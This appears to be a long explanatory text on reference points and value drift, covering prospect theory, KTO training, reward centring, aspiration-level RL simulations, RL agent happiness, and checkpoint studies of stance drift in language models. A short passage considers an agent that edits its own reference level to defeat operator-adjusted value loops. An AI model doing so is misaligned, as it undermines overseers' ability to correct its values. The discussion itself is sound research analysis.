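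When prices are uncertain, her expectations affect how much she will pay. Suppose she expected either to get the shoes free or to face a price too high to pay, and an intermediate price turns up instead. She will pay up to $70 if she thought the chance of free shoes was 10 percent, but up to $97 if she thought it was 90 percent, because she has become attached to the idea of owning them. A low expected price can also reduce what she will pay. If she was certain of paying $60, she will pay up to $120, but if she was certain of getting the shoes free, she will pay no more than $100, because any price feels like a loss.

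A later paper, *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, applies the theory to gambling and insurance, and finds that people who expect to take a risk are less averse to it. Suppose the weights are the same as before and the bet is an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. Someone who expected no bet scores it at −40 and declines. For someone who expected to take it, accepting scores −47.5 but backing out scores −60, because she would be giving up the $110 she might have won. The odds and the value of money are the same for both people. If one person's expectation changed in this way between January and June, her choices would show value drift under the behavioural definition, unless her expectation counts as part of her information, and restoring the old expectation would restore the old choice.

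The theory also predicts when people stop working. Several studies of New York taxi drivers found that those who earned more early in the day tended to quit sooner, as if they had a daily income target. In Kőszegi and Rabin's account, the target is the income a driver expected. An unexpectedly good morning takes her past it and makes her more likely to go home. If she knows a holiday will be busy, her target is higher from the start, so she is more likely to turn up and to keep driving. A fixed target would wrongly imply that predictably higher pay makes people work less.

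*Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) also models people as reacting to news about the future, with bad news hurting more than good news pleases. An artificial agent would resemble them if it maximised its own prediction errors and gave negative ones extra weight. If its predictions were accurate, its positive and negative errors would cancel out on average before weighting, so the extra weight would make surprises a loss on average. For example, if losses count double, news that is equally likely to be 1 better or 1 worse than predicted is worth −0.5 on average. The agent would therefore have a reason to prefer predictable situations, even if they gave somewhat less reward.

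### A reference point in a training loss

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a reference point from prospect theory into language model training. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from single answers marked as good or bad. The standard alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better.

KTO measures how much training has changed the probability of an answer y to a prompt x, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before training:

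$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Ethayarajh and colleagues call this quantity the implied reward, although the model never receives it. The reference point z₀ is the average of ρ over the answers that the current model would give. It is 0 at the start and grows as the model moves away from the frozen copy. Each example then has the value

$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(k(\rho - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(k(z_0-\rho)\big) & \text{if it is bad}\end{cases}$$

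where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, k sets its steepness, and the two λs weight good and bad examples. Training tries to raise v. Making a good answer more likely in some blunt way, which changes the model's other answers just as much, raises z₀ along with ρ and achieves nothing. The model has to learn what distinguishes the good answer.

The curve is steepest at z₀, so examples with ρ near z₀ influence training the most. With k = 0.1, the slope for an answer whose ρ is 60 away from z₀ is about a hundredth of the slope at z₀. A shift in z₀ can therefore change how the model resolves conflicts between examples. It can't make an update push against an answer labeled good, because the label alone determines the update's direction.

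KTO also lacks the features that caused problems earlier. The algorithm treats z₀ as a constant in each update, so it does not train the model to keep its own reference point low. Despite the method's name, its curve has no kink, and λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it usually worked best to give good examples up to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion.

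In one model, the S-shape of the curve mattered more than the position of its zero, the reference point. Removing the reference point lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 53.5 to 49.5, and the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 49.0. Scores on two other tests hardly changed. Replacing the curve with a straight line reduced the reasoning score to 6.1.

A moving zero point can be useful without any psychology behind it. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, showed that training a model to classify answers as good or bad also pushes down an upper bound on the DPO loss. The gap between the bound and the loss depends on

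$$e^{-(\rho_{\text{good}}-\delta)} + e^{\,\rho_{\text{bad}}-\delta}$$

which is smallest when the shift δ is midway between the two. If the implied rewards are 5 and 3, the expression is about 20 without a shift and 0.74 with δ = 4. The good answer leads by 2 in both cases. In practice, Jung and colleagues track the midpoint with a moving average. Adding this shift clearly improved their classifier, while KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on one of their two datasets. The difference may lie partly in the treatment of hard examples. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) credits the classifier loss with preserving informative gradients, whereas KTO mostly ignores examples far from its reference point. That protects KTO from mislabelled data, but may also stop it from learning something difficult and true.

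Later comparisons give little reason to think that KTO's human-like value function gives it a special advantage. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained models of several sizes with the same data and code. On GSM8K, KTO beat DPO by 51.2 to 49.1 percent at 1.5 billion parameters, but lost by 80.2 to 83.9 percent at 7 billion. None of the DPO variants Li tested, including KTO, was significantly better than the original. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves think people almost certainly judge text differently from money. KTO is still used where feedback comes one answer at a time, for example in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), which applies it to programming.

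Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) went further in *Humanline*, replacing the frozen copy every few steps with a recent version of the model. They argue that the standard for judging a model should change as the model does. They also limit how much any single word can contribute. With both changes, models trained on a fixed set of answers followed instructions as well as models trained on fresh ones, and most of the gain came from updating the copy. In mathematics, replacing the copy at every step made training collapse, but replacing it every 12 to 24 steps worked.

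This change matters more for value drift than a moving z₀ does. With a frozen copy, ρ measures how far the model has moved since training began, but with a moving copy it measures only the distance since the last replacement. If an answer's probability doubles between replacements, ρ never exceeds 0.69, but after ten replacements the answer is 1,024 times as likely as it was at the start. Liu and colleagues measured the quality of answers, not changes in what the models favoured, so it is still unclear whether such drift occurs in practice. A developer can guard against it by keeping the original model and also measuring the distance from it.

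### Adaptation and satiation

Adaptation moves the reference level from which gains and losses are measured, while satiation lowers the value of consuming more. Both make the next helping less enjoyable, so they are easy to confuse, but Baucells and Sarin modelled them separately. Their numerical examples use a square-root value function, with losses weighted by 2.25. Suppose someone consumed one unit yesterday and half of it carries over, either into her reference level or into her level of satiation.

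| Carry-over | Utility of another unit today | Utility of none | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptation | 0.71 | −1.59 | 2.30 |
| Satiation | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |

The adapted consumer enjoys the second unit less but will pay more than twice as much for it, because going without it has become a loss, whereas the satiated consumer enjoys it less and wants it less. With a straight-line value function, adaptation would leave willingness to pay at 1, so the increase comes from the function's curvature and the weight on losses.

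Adaptation and satiation also lead to different choices over time. In one of Baucells and Sarin's examples, a consumer picks one of two goods in each of ten periods. If she adapts to her favourite, the best plan is to choose it every time. If she becomes satiated with it, the best plan is mostly to alternate. They quote Adam Smith's remark that the stomach limits the desire for food, while the desire for fine houses, clothes and furniture seems to have no limit. Adapting to a good therefore won't make an agent content with a limited amount of it.

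### The argument from hedonic loops

The essay *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* draws a more hopeful lesson from human adaptation. Hunger makes people seek food and a meal makes them stop, while good and bad moods fade. The essay treats these as cases in which a simple control system changes the goals of a learning brain, and the brain rarely resists. Since insects have such loops too, the essay argues, the underlying algorithm must be simple. It should therefore be possible to build reinforcement learners whose values people can safely adjust while the learners are running.

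Hunger and the hedonic treadmill, however, support different conclusions. Satiation makes a hungry person stop eating, whereas adaptation on the treadmill leaves people pursuing more as strongly as before, or more strongly. The surveys of life satisfaction also do not show that people's goals change when their satisfaction fades. The argument therefore has to rest mostly on bodily drives.

Even hunger may not change any value. A commenter on the essay points out that "food is worth a lot when I am hungry" can be a single fixed reward rule with hunger as one of its inputs. If three slot machines dispense food, company and rest, and a learner's needs change, the learner faces the same problem as it would if the machines' odds changed. It does better if it can sense the change, but its values stay the same in both cases. The essay's first footnote allows for this reading. If this reading is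 right, a hungry animal's search for food is not evidence that the animal would accept a new rule.

The author's best reply is Morrison and Berridge's salt experiment. Animals that disliked very salty water sought it out as soon as they became short of salt for the first time, so they could not have learned by trial and error that salt is good when they lack it. The author infers that the brain stores separate values for different rewards and can reweight them instantly. A commenter suggests instead that the animals imagine the taste and how it would now feel. Under either explanation, the experiment is good evidence that behaviour can change quickly without retraining.

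The author proposes building this into machines with the *reward basis model*. The agent learns a separate value estimate for each kind of reward, such as food or water, and adds them up with weights that an outside system can change. For a fixed policy this sum is exact, because the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their values. But new weights usually require a new policy, and then the sum can be wrong. If one route leads to 10 units of food and another to 10 of water, the best values for the two rewards add up to 20, although no single trip can earn more than 10. Blending policies instead of values can also fail. Another commenter notes that a driver who averages "turn left" and "turn right" goes straight on at the junction. The brain is thought to avoid this by letting one plan suppress the others.

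The claim that such changes are safe is the weakest part of the argument. The brain's control system belongs to the organism it regulates, and evolution shaped the two together, whereas an operator's interests may conflict with what the agent is pursuing. The essay concedes in its third footnote that people sometimes defeat their own loops, for example by vomiting after a meal, and that many would probably remove the loops that stop pleasure from lasting if they could. An agent that maximises relative reward and can edit its own reference level would have the same motive, at the rate of 10 or 100 to 1 calculated above. People mostly can't control their own adaptation, so its stability is poor evidence about an agent that can.

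## Simulations of agents with adapting reference levels

In a simulation, a programmer can set an agent's reference level, control how it changes, and inspect everything the agent has learned. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used simulations to study why people get used to good things and compare what they have with what they want, even though both habits seem to make them unhappy. They searched for the reward function that makes a simple learning agent most successful, to see whether it would include a reference level.

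### A reward with three parts

Dubey and colleagues separate the objective reward, which measures success at the designer's task, from the subjective reward, which is the number the agent learns from. The designer wants as much objective reward as possible over the agent's limited lifetime, but can choose any subjective reward of the form

$$f = w_1\,r + w_2\,[\,r - Q(s,a)\,] + w_3\,(r-\rho)$$

Here r is the objective reward and each weight lies between 0 and 1. The expectation term, weighted by w₂, subtracts the agent's value estimate for the action, so the reference level moves as the agent learns. The comparison term, weighted by w₃, subtracts an aspiration level ρ that the designer sets.

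The agents use Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99, and their value estimates start at 0. They move around a walled grid of 49 squares. One square holds food and gives a reward of 1 per step, poison squares give −1, and sinkholes give nothing but are very hard to leave. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights, along with many aspiration levels, learning rates and rates of random exploration, on 100 versions of the grid, and compared the best agent of each type.

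When the food stayed in one place and the agent could sit on it, the best comparison agent collected 2,097 units of food in 2,500 steps. The best expectation agent collected 1,447, and the best agent with only objective reward collected 1,322. The gap comes from exploration. With an aspiration level of 0.9, the comparison agent gets −0.9 every time it visits an empty square, so it soon values the squares it has visited below those it has never tried, which are still at 0. The objective agent values all empty squares at 0 until it first finds food, so it wanders at random until then.

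Subtracting a fixed aspiration level cannot change which policy is best in a task that never ends. It helps only because of where the estimates start, as one can see by rewriting the prediction error:

$$r-\rho+\gamma\max Q' - Q \;=\; r+\gamma\max(Q'+c)-(Q+c), \qquad c=\frac{\rho}{1-\gamma}$$

An agent that subtracts ρ and starts all its estimates at 0 therefore makes the same choices as an agent that subtracts nothing and starts them at c. With ρ = 0.95, c is 95, while the true value of sitting on the food is 100. Starting with high estimates, called *optimistic initialisation*, is a common way to make an agent explore. Dubey and colleagues tested it against comparison and concluded that comparison does not reduce to it. For a fixed aspiration level, that conclusion is hard to reconcile with this equivalence, unless their optimistic agents started from lower values.

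The expectation term, by contrast, does change what the agent ends up pursuing. Once learning has settled, the estimates satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{(w_1+w_2+w_3)\,r - w_3\,\rho + \gamma\max_{a'} Q(s',a')}{1+w_2}$$

so the agent behaves as if its discount factor were γ/(1+w₂). With full weight on expectation, 0.99 becomes 0.495. In the two-loop task from the theory of average reward, an agent needs a discount factor above about 0.84 to wait for the larger reward. An expectation weight of 0.18 is enough to make it take the smaller one. The gridworlds contain no such choice between a small early reward and a large late one, so this cost does not show up in the totals.

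### When the food moves

In the next experiment, the food moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps of a 5,000-step lifetime. The mean totals were 840 for objective reward only, 1,483 for expectation only, 2,669 for comparison only and 2,846 for expectation plus comparison. The objective-only agent's total is lower than the 1,250 steps the food spends in its first corner, as one would expect from an agent that finds one source and then hardly ever finds another.

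To explain the differences, Dubey and colleagues used a corridor of four squares with food at one end. With an aspiration level of 0.95, the objective agent's expected reward at the food square is 1 per step forever, so the square's learned value approaches 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The comparison agent's expected reward is only 0.05 per step, so its value for the square approaches 5. For the combined agent, the equation above gives a value of 1.05/1.01, or about 1.04.

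The table follows each agent after the food disappears, assuming fully learned values and a learning rate of 0.1. An agent leaves when it values staying less than an alternative, and untried alternatives have a value of 0.

| Agent | Value of staying at the food | Change after the first step without food | Steps until the value reaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 100 | −0.1 | Never; still 29 after 1,250 steps |
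| Comparison | 5 | −0.1 | 52 |
| Expectation and comparison | 1.04 | −0.2 | 7 |

The objective and comparison agents lower their estimates at the same speed, but the comparison agent's estimate has to fall much less. The expectation term doubles the speed, because the missing reward now lowers both the subjective reward and the prediction error computed from it.

The agents change their behaviour because the food has gone, and they all still favour food over empty squares, so none of this is value drift. The reference level only affects how long an agent keeps acting on an outdated estimate.

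### Aspirations that are too high or too low

The aspiration level has to suit the environment. If it is −0.1, every empty square gives a subjective reward of 0.1, and the agent tends to settle wherever it is. It would value the food at 110, compared with 10 for the empty square, but it will probably never find the food. If the level is too high, the agent soon gives a very low value to every square it visits, and it learns a poor route.

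A high reference level hurt performance in a larger grid of 169 squares, where food was rare and each visit to it moved the agent to a random square. The best comparison agent collected 103 units in 12,500 steps, compared with 130 for expectation plus comparison and 134 for all three terms. Dubey and colleagues then simplified the grid by removing the hazards and always returning the agent to its starting area. The comparison agent again did worst, collecting 132 units, compared with 145 and 153 for the other two.

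In this simplified grid, the comparison agent developed what looks like an aversion to food. It visited some of the squares next to the food more often than the food itself, and from the square to the left of the food, its learned route took three steps instead of one. This is probably because eating sends the agent back to the start. Each return lowers the estimated value of the empty squares there a little further, until the agent avoids the food that sends it back to them. The problem developed late. At step 6,000 the comparison agent moved much like the combined agent, but by step 8,000 it was lingering near the food.

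Adding the expectation term prevented the aversion. When the estimate for an empty square is already negative, a reward of 0 is better than expected, so the term pushes the estimate back up. Without the term, the value of a square that never gives a reward can sink to −100ρ, but with full weight on both terms, it stops at about −ρ. Dubey and colleagues also lowered the aspiration level by 10 percent halfway through the agent's life, which raised the comparison agent's mean from 132 to 145. They say this did better than the combined agent but print the same mean and standard deviation for both, so one pair of figures is probably a misprint.

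The aversion arises because the agent's estimates have become wrong. It resembles value drift in behaviour, since the agent used to walk straight to the food and later avoids it in the same grid under the same reward rule, but the definition of value drift holds the agent's information fixed. With correct estimates, this agent would still go straight to the food. More experience can also correct the aversion. In the four-square corridor, with the aspiration level set at three times its best value, the agent had the right policy at step 20, the wrong one at step 60 and the right one again by step 100.

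The aversion is therefore a learning error, although in the larger grid it lasted until the end of the agent's life. An operator with only a log of the agent's movements could not tell whether the detour came from such an error or from the subjective reward itself. In a simulation, the operator can compute the exact values from the known map and the subjective reward. If the direct route has the higher value and the agent still takes the detour, its estimates are wrong.

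### Aspirations that keep rising

Dubey and colleagues also had agents choose among ten slot machines for 5,000 steps. The best machine paid 1 on average and the others between −1 and 0.9. An agent with a fixed aspiration level of 3.5 earned 4,649, compared with 4,384 for the objective agent. Raising the level in stages from 2 to 3.5 during the first 200 steps increased the total to 4,796. UCB, a standard method that adds a bonus to options the agent has tried less often, earned 4,876. Comparison is therefore a useful way to explore, but not the best one. When all ten machines paid almost the same, comparison made no difference to earnings.

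In a version where every machine's average payoff drifted at random, the agent with a fixed aspiration level earned 30,880, less than the objective agent's 32,220. The best strategy was to start the level at 1.5 and raise it by 0.005 at every step, which earned 34,609. The level reached about 26.5 by the end, and the agent's subjective reward fell throughout.

A rising reference level probably helps because it makes neglected machines look better. The agent judged each machine against the level at the time it last played that machine. If that was 400 steps ago, when the level was 2 points lower, the machine now looks about 2 points better than it would on a fresh trial. People and language models made errors in much the same way in the slot machine experiments, where they judged options against different reference levels. Here the distortion is useful because old estimates are unreliable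 in a changing world, so the machine deserves another try.

In this case, a moving reference level changes an agent's choices under an unchanged reward rule, but it does not change the agent's goal. If the payoffs stopped changing and the aspiration level stopped rising, the agent would go back to ranking the machines by what they pay.

### Learning the reference level from experience

The designers of these simulations chose the aspiration level by trying many values, whereas an agent that uses reward centring estimates it from its own rewards. Naik and colleagues tested reward centring on a queueing task in which jobs of four priorities arrive one at a time. Accepting a job earns a reward proportional to its priority but occupies a server that a more valuable job might need later.

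As the discount factor rose from 0.5 to 0.999, the typical value learned by ordinary Q-learning grew from 4.78 to 1,434, and its performance worsened at the high end of that range. With centring, the typical value stayed between 0.12 and 0.51, and performance was at least as good at every discount factor.

They then added −8, −4, 4 or 8 to every reward in the task. The best policy is the same in every version, but ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently across versions. The algebra for aspiration levels explains this, since adding 8 to every reward at a discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect as lowering every starting estimate by 800. A centred agent soon learned the new average reward and performed similarly in all five versions. Naik and colleagues found the same robustness in Catch, a game of catching falling fruit, including with a neural network.

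The off-policy error from the two-loop task also appeared in these experiments. Naik and colleagues used a row of seven states that gives a reward of 7 for leaving at the right end and 1 for leaving at the left, after which the agent returns to the middle. A policy that goes left and right equally often averages a reward of 0.25 per step. When the data came from a policy that went right 70 percent of the time, the running average climbed from 0 to about 0.5. The error in the value estimates dropped sharply as the average passed the correct 0.25, rose again as it overshot, and then fell as the estimates adjusted to the wrong level. Anyone who checked the error only at its low point would have thought learning was almost complete. Estimating the average from prediction errors came much closer to 0.25 and produced a smoother curve.

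Centring with the wrong average doesn't change how the values rank, but centring can do more serious harm in a task that ends. Suppose an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the exit. The average reward is then −1, so centring turns every reward into 0 and the agent no longer has any reason to leave.

Naik and colleagues also suggest that centring would make it practical for an agent to change its discount factor during its life. Such a change mostly affects the shared term in the values, which the agent can recompute instantly from its estimated average reward. The agent could then use a low discount factor to learn quickly after the world changes and a higher one when the world is predictable. Unlike a baseline shift, changing the discount factor would change the agent's preferences. In the two-loop task, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 reverses the agent's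 choice.

### Deep networks in tasks without an end

Most of these agents are small enough to store their values in a table. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, ran similar tests with neural networks controlling simulated robots. They trained four common algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) on 15 tasks, such as walking, swimming and pushing an object to a target.

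Adding 100 to every reward lowered performance in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm. In 13 of them, the trained agent ended up worse than one that moved at random. In the walking and running tasks, the best algorithm normally earns between 4 and 13 per step, and the differences between good and bad movements are even smaller. At a discount factor of 0.99, the shift adds 10,000 to every value, so even a 1 percent error in estimating them can easily exceed those differences.

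Centring completely removed the harm from shifted rewards. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 also hurt most agents, and centring greatly reduced this harm but often did not eliminate it. In Naik and colleagues' experiments on small problems, by contrast, centred agents performed well even at discount factors close to 1. In complex tasks, the large shared constant is evidently not the only obstacle to learning about the distant future.

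Centring also helped when the rewards were not shifted. The average gain, measured from the performance of a random policy, was 158 percent for SAC, 51 percent for DDPG, 22 percent for TD3 and 9 percent for PPO. The SAC average is misleading because one swimming task gained 2,273 percent, while the other 14 tasks averaged 7 percent. In six Atari games, centring improved DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, by 11 percent on average. Even a plain running average of rewards worked surprisingly well with algorithms that reuse old data. In theory it converges to the wrong number, but a rough estimate still removes much of the constant.

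In the same study, changing the agents' objective altered what they pursued, whereas shifting the rewards did not. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu trained some walking agents to maximise reward indefinitely, with a penalty of 10 whenever the robot was about to fall and the simulator reset it. They trained others to maximise reward only up to the first reset. The first kind could take more risks because they would keep earning reward after a reset. Both kinds were then run for 10,000 steps in the version of the task that continues after a reset. With a humanoid robot and SAC, the first kind earned 8.0 per step and needed about 164 resets, while the second kind earned 6.2 and needed between one and two.

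### Two kinds of prediction error

Learning the average from prediction errors carries its own risk in deep networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, Rojas and Lee (2026) point out that "prediction error" can mean either the gap between the target and the prediction before an update, or the change the update makes to the prediction, divided by the learning rate.

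When a table stores the estimates, the prediction error always equals the change in the estimate divided by the learning rate. The warehouse robot's estimate was 5 and its target was 7.4, so the error was 2.4. A learning rate of 0.1 moved the estimate by 0.24, and 0.24 divided by 0.1 is also 2.4. A network stores its estimates in shared weights, so the same update might move the estimate by 0.6, and dividing by the learning rate would then give 6. For a linear function of the input features, this second quantity is the error multiplied by the sum of the squared features, which is 2.5 in this example. No simple formula connects the two quantities when a network has several layers and its updates combine many experiences. In Rojas and Lee's tests, the gap between them was larger in more complex networks and shrank as learning settled.

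The convergence proof for Differential Q-learning requires the estimated average reward to move in step with the value estimates. In a deep network, the standard update doesn't keep the two matched, and the discrepancies accumulate in the estimated average, which then enters the next prediction error. In the Atari game Breakout, Rojas and Lee found that the standard update could make the estimated average diverge. Updating it with the actual change in the predictions kept it much steadier and improved scores early in training. They present accumulated discrepancies as one cause of the instability and leave open whether there are others.

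Divergence does not always occur. In Pong, reward centring was stable with either quantity, although the agent scored higher with the second. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu used the standard one throughout and still found gains in most tasks. But the Breakout result means that a developer cannot assume a learned reference level is close to the average reward. If an agent learns from its own current behaviour, the developer could detect a gap by logging the actual average reward alongside the learned reference level.

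A corrupted average is a learning error, like the aversion to food. A constant error would not change the agent's preferences. But if the average keeps moving, the agent may update some estimates against one level and some against another, which makes its comparisons between options unreliable.

### Simulated pain

*Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, 2026) adds a fourth term to the reward used by Dubey and colleagues. The agent treats each negative subjective reward as a noxious sensation and every other one as a harmless one. It uses the sequence of sensations to estimate the probability that it is in pain, and subtracts a multiple of that probability from its reward.

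They built two versions of this estimate. In the "normal" model, a noxious sensation occurs 80 percent of the time when the agent is in pain and 10 percent of the time when it is not, so the estimate follows events. In the "chronic" model, pain tends to persist, and noxious sensations are equally likely with and without it. The table gives mean totals for the best agents in a 49-square grid without poison or sinkholes, where the food moved every 1,250 steps.

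| Rest of the reward | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective only | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
| Expectation only | 2,371 | 3,896 | 4,198 |
| Comparison only | 4,171 | 4,173 | 4,178 |
| Expectation and comparison | 4,194 | 4,223 | 4,235 |

In the column without pain, the four types of agent rank in the same order as in the original simulations, but adding expectation to comparison gains only 23 units instead of 177. The benefit of comparison therefore looks robust, while the extra benefit of expectation seems to depend on the grid.

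Pain helped a great deal when the agent had no aspiration level and hardly at all when it had one, which suggests that the two have the same effect. The equivalence is almost exact in the chronic model. Its sensations carry no information, so the estimated probability of pain stays at about 0.78 and the agent subtracts a constant. Petrowski and Gašić compare it to a fixed aspiration level. In the objective-only row, the agent effectively subtracts a constant even with the normal model, because the reward in that grid is never negative. The agent therefore never has a noxious sensation, and its estimate settles at about 0.05.

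With the expectation term, normal pain does respond to events, and the estimate can rise to about 0.75 when food goes missing, which makes the agent leave sooner. But the chronic model, which subtracts a constant, did better there too. These results are good evidence that a penalty on empty squares speeds up exploration, but only weak evidence that an agent benefits from modelling its own pain.

Petrowski and Gašić also draw a parallel with addiction. In the best chronic-pain agents, the full subjective reward, which they call "well-being", was negative except on the food, where it rose to about zero. This follows from the weights the search selected. In the objective-only case, the food adds 0.7 and the pain term subtracts 0.9 × 0.78, or about 0.7. The search favours a constant close to the food's reward for the same reason that it favoured aspiration levels near 0.9 in the original grid.

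### Whether relative reward is happiness

Dubey and colleagues also use subjective reward as a rough measure of an agent's momentary happiness, though they caution that this is a great simplification. By this measure, the agents that collect the most food tend to be moderately unhappy, and the slot machine player with rising aspirations gets unhappier as it keeps earning.

Such readings depend entirely on where zero is set. If we add 0.7 to all the rewards of the objective-only agent with chronic pain, raise all its starting estimates by 70, and keep its random moves the same, it will take exactly the same action at every step of its life. But its reward is now 0.7 on the food and 0 elsewhere, so its life would be read as fairly pleasant instead of miserable, and its behaviour doesn't favour either reading.

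*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) starts from this problem. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the learning problem essentially unchanged, so the paper argues that it should not turn an unhappy agent into a happy one. It defines happiness as the prediction error instead. The chronic-pain agent and its shifted twin have identical prediction errors at every step, so they are equally happy under this definition.

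The definition counts news as well as rewards. In one of the paper's examples, an airline passenger is enjoying a free drink when she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is better than she expected, but her expected future is now much worse, so she is unhappy overall. If she had been sure from the start that the plane would crash, the announcement would change little and the drink would make her happy.

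Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that fully understands its world has an average happiness of zero. They connect this to the hedonic treadmill, and *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) explains habituation in the same way. When a familiar reward stops, the prediction error turns negative, which the paper identifies with distress.

The zero average is also the definition's main weakness. An agent that has learned to expect a reward of −1 at every step is exactly as happy as one that has learned to expect +1. People do not seem to work like this, since those who become disabled often remain less satisfied for years, long after their condition has stopped being a surprise. The definition also has an awkward consequence for Q-learning agents that keep exploring at random after they have learned the best policy. Because Q-learning estimates what the best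 actions would earn, these agents are unhappy on average in any world where their random actions earn less than the best ones.

Daswani and Leike compared their definition of happiness with the happiness ratings from the smartphone version of Rutledge and colleagues' gambling task. Its average correlation with the ratings was 0.56, compared with 0.60 for the original model and 0.59 for a model based on accumulated reward. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive. Expected rewards in the game were close to zero, so prediction errors were nearly equal to the rewards.

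Prediction error may also be the wrong measure of pleasure. An essay on Reducing Suffering, a website about the ethics of suffering, reviews evidence that learning and liking are separate processes in the brain. Dopamine activity resembles a prediction error, but changing dopamine levels alters how strongly animals and people want a reward and often leaves their signs of pleasure unchanged. The essay still gives present reinforcement learners a small amount of moral weight. One of its examples is a program that learns to balance a pole, with a reward of 0 when the pole is nearly upright, −1 when it tilts and −1,000 when it falls. Treating an animal this way would be outrageous. But if the task never ended, the programmer could add 1,000 to each reward, making them all zero or positive, without changing the best way to balance the pole.

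The zero point does affect behaviour when an agent can stop. If switching itself off is worth 0, an agent that correctly expects only negative rewards will do so, and one that expects only positive rewards will carry on. As long as being off stayed at 0, adding a constant to the other rewards could change that choice, so the zero point would not be arbitrary. The choice would show whether the agent prefers to stop or continue, but an agent could prefer to stop without feeling anything.

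## Training experiments on value drift in language models

Developers save copies of a language model's weights, called *checkpoints*, at regular intervals during training. Researchers can put the same questions to checkpoints from before, during and after training and see whether the answers favour different outcomes. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found clear changes this way. But they varied the training data, the reward or the training method, and none varied only the reference level, so they are good evidence that training can cause value drift but only indirect evidence about the effect of a moving reference level.

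### Stances across checkpoints

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how models' stances on contested topics changed during training. They selected 550 questions that call for a value judgement, 50 on each of 11 topics, from a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or take no side. The model's stance on a topic is the average of these probabilities, and the *drift magnitude* is the change in that stance between two checkpoints. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent of them.

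The questions stay the same, so this measure comes close to the definition of value drift. But it measures what a model writes about a topic, not what it chooses when the choice has consequences. It also counts a refusal to answer as taking no side.

Most of the drift came from *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Bhatia and colleagues compared two popular sets of examples. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, while Alpaca contains tasks and answers that a language model generated. When they trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat, the share of its answers that took no side on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. That share was already close to its peak after 9 percent of the training. With Alpaca, the share of neutral answers rose by only 1 point, and the share of supportive answers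 rose by 15.

The training examples lean the same way as the models trained on them. Of the WildChat conversations on these topics, 72 percent were neutral, while 67 percent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them views on immigration. In a sample of the neutral WildChat answers, 62 percent were refusals, so the model may have learned to avoid the subject rather than to express a moderate opinion.

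The next stage is usually preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues tried three algorithms. PPO trains a separate reward model on the pairs, then trains the language model to score well with it. DPO learns from the pairs directly, by comparing the model with a frozen copy of itself, and SimPO does so without the frozen copy. On a standard dataset, support for immigration rose by 11 points with PPO, 2 with DPO and 18 with SimPO. Support for abortion rose by 5, 7 and 11 points respectively. The better and worse answers in such datasets mostly take the same side and differ in tone or length, so they contain little information about which side to take.

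To give the algorithms a stronger signal, Bhatia and colleagues had another language model write one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained the Llama model once with the supportive answers marked as better and once with the opposed ones. Reversing the marks changes the reward under PPO, whose reward model learns from them, and changes the training data under DPO and SimPO. The table shows how much more common the favoured stance became, in percentage points.

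| Topic | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0 | 53 | 15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | 8 | 46 | 2 |
| Abortion | Support | −1 | 84 | 43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | 1 | 90 | 0 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances a model already leans towards and shifts it only partway towards others. The immigration figures fit this conclusion, but on abortion DPO moved the model almost completely in either direction. They attribute SimPO's smaller effect to its target margin, because the training signal weakens once the better answer leads by more than that margin.

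Some of this difference may come from DPO taking larger steps, since its learning rate was 20 times as high as that of PPO and SimPO, in line with recommended settings for each method. PPO also produced large shifts with another starting model, raising opposition to climate action by 42 points and to progressive economic policy by 54.

### The KL penalty

PPO's small shifts probably owe something to its *KL penalty*, which charges a model for departing from a reference policy. This is usually a frozen copy of the model from before the current stage of training. Instead of reward alone, the model maximises the average, over its own answers, of

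$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\rho(x,y)$$

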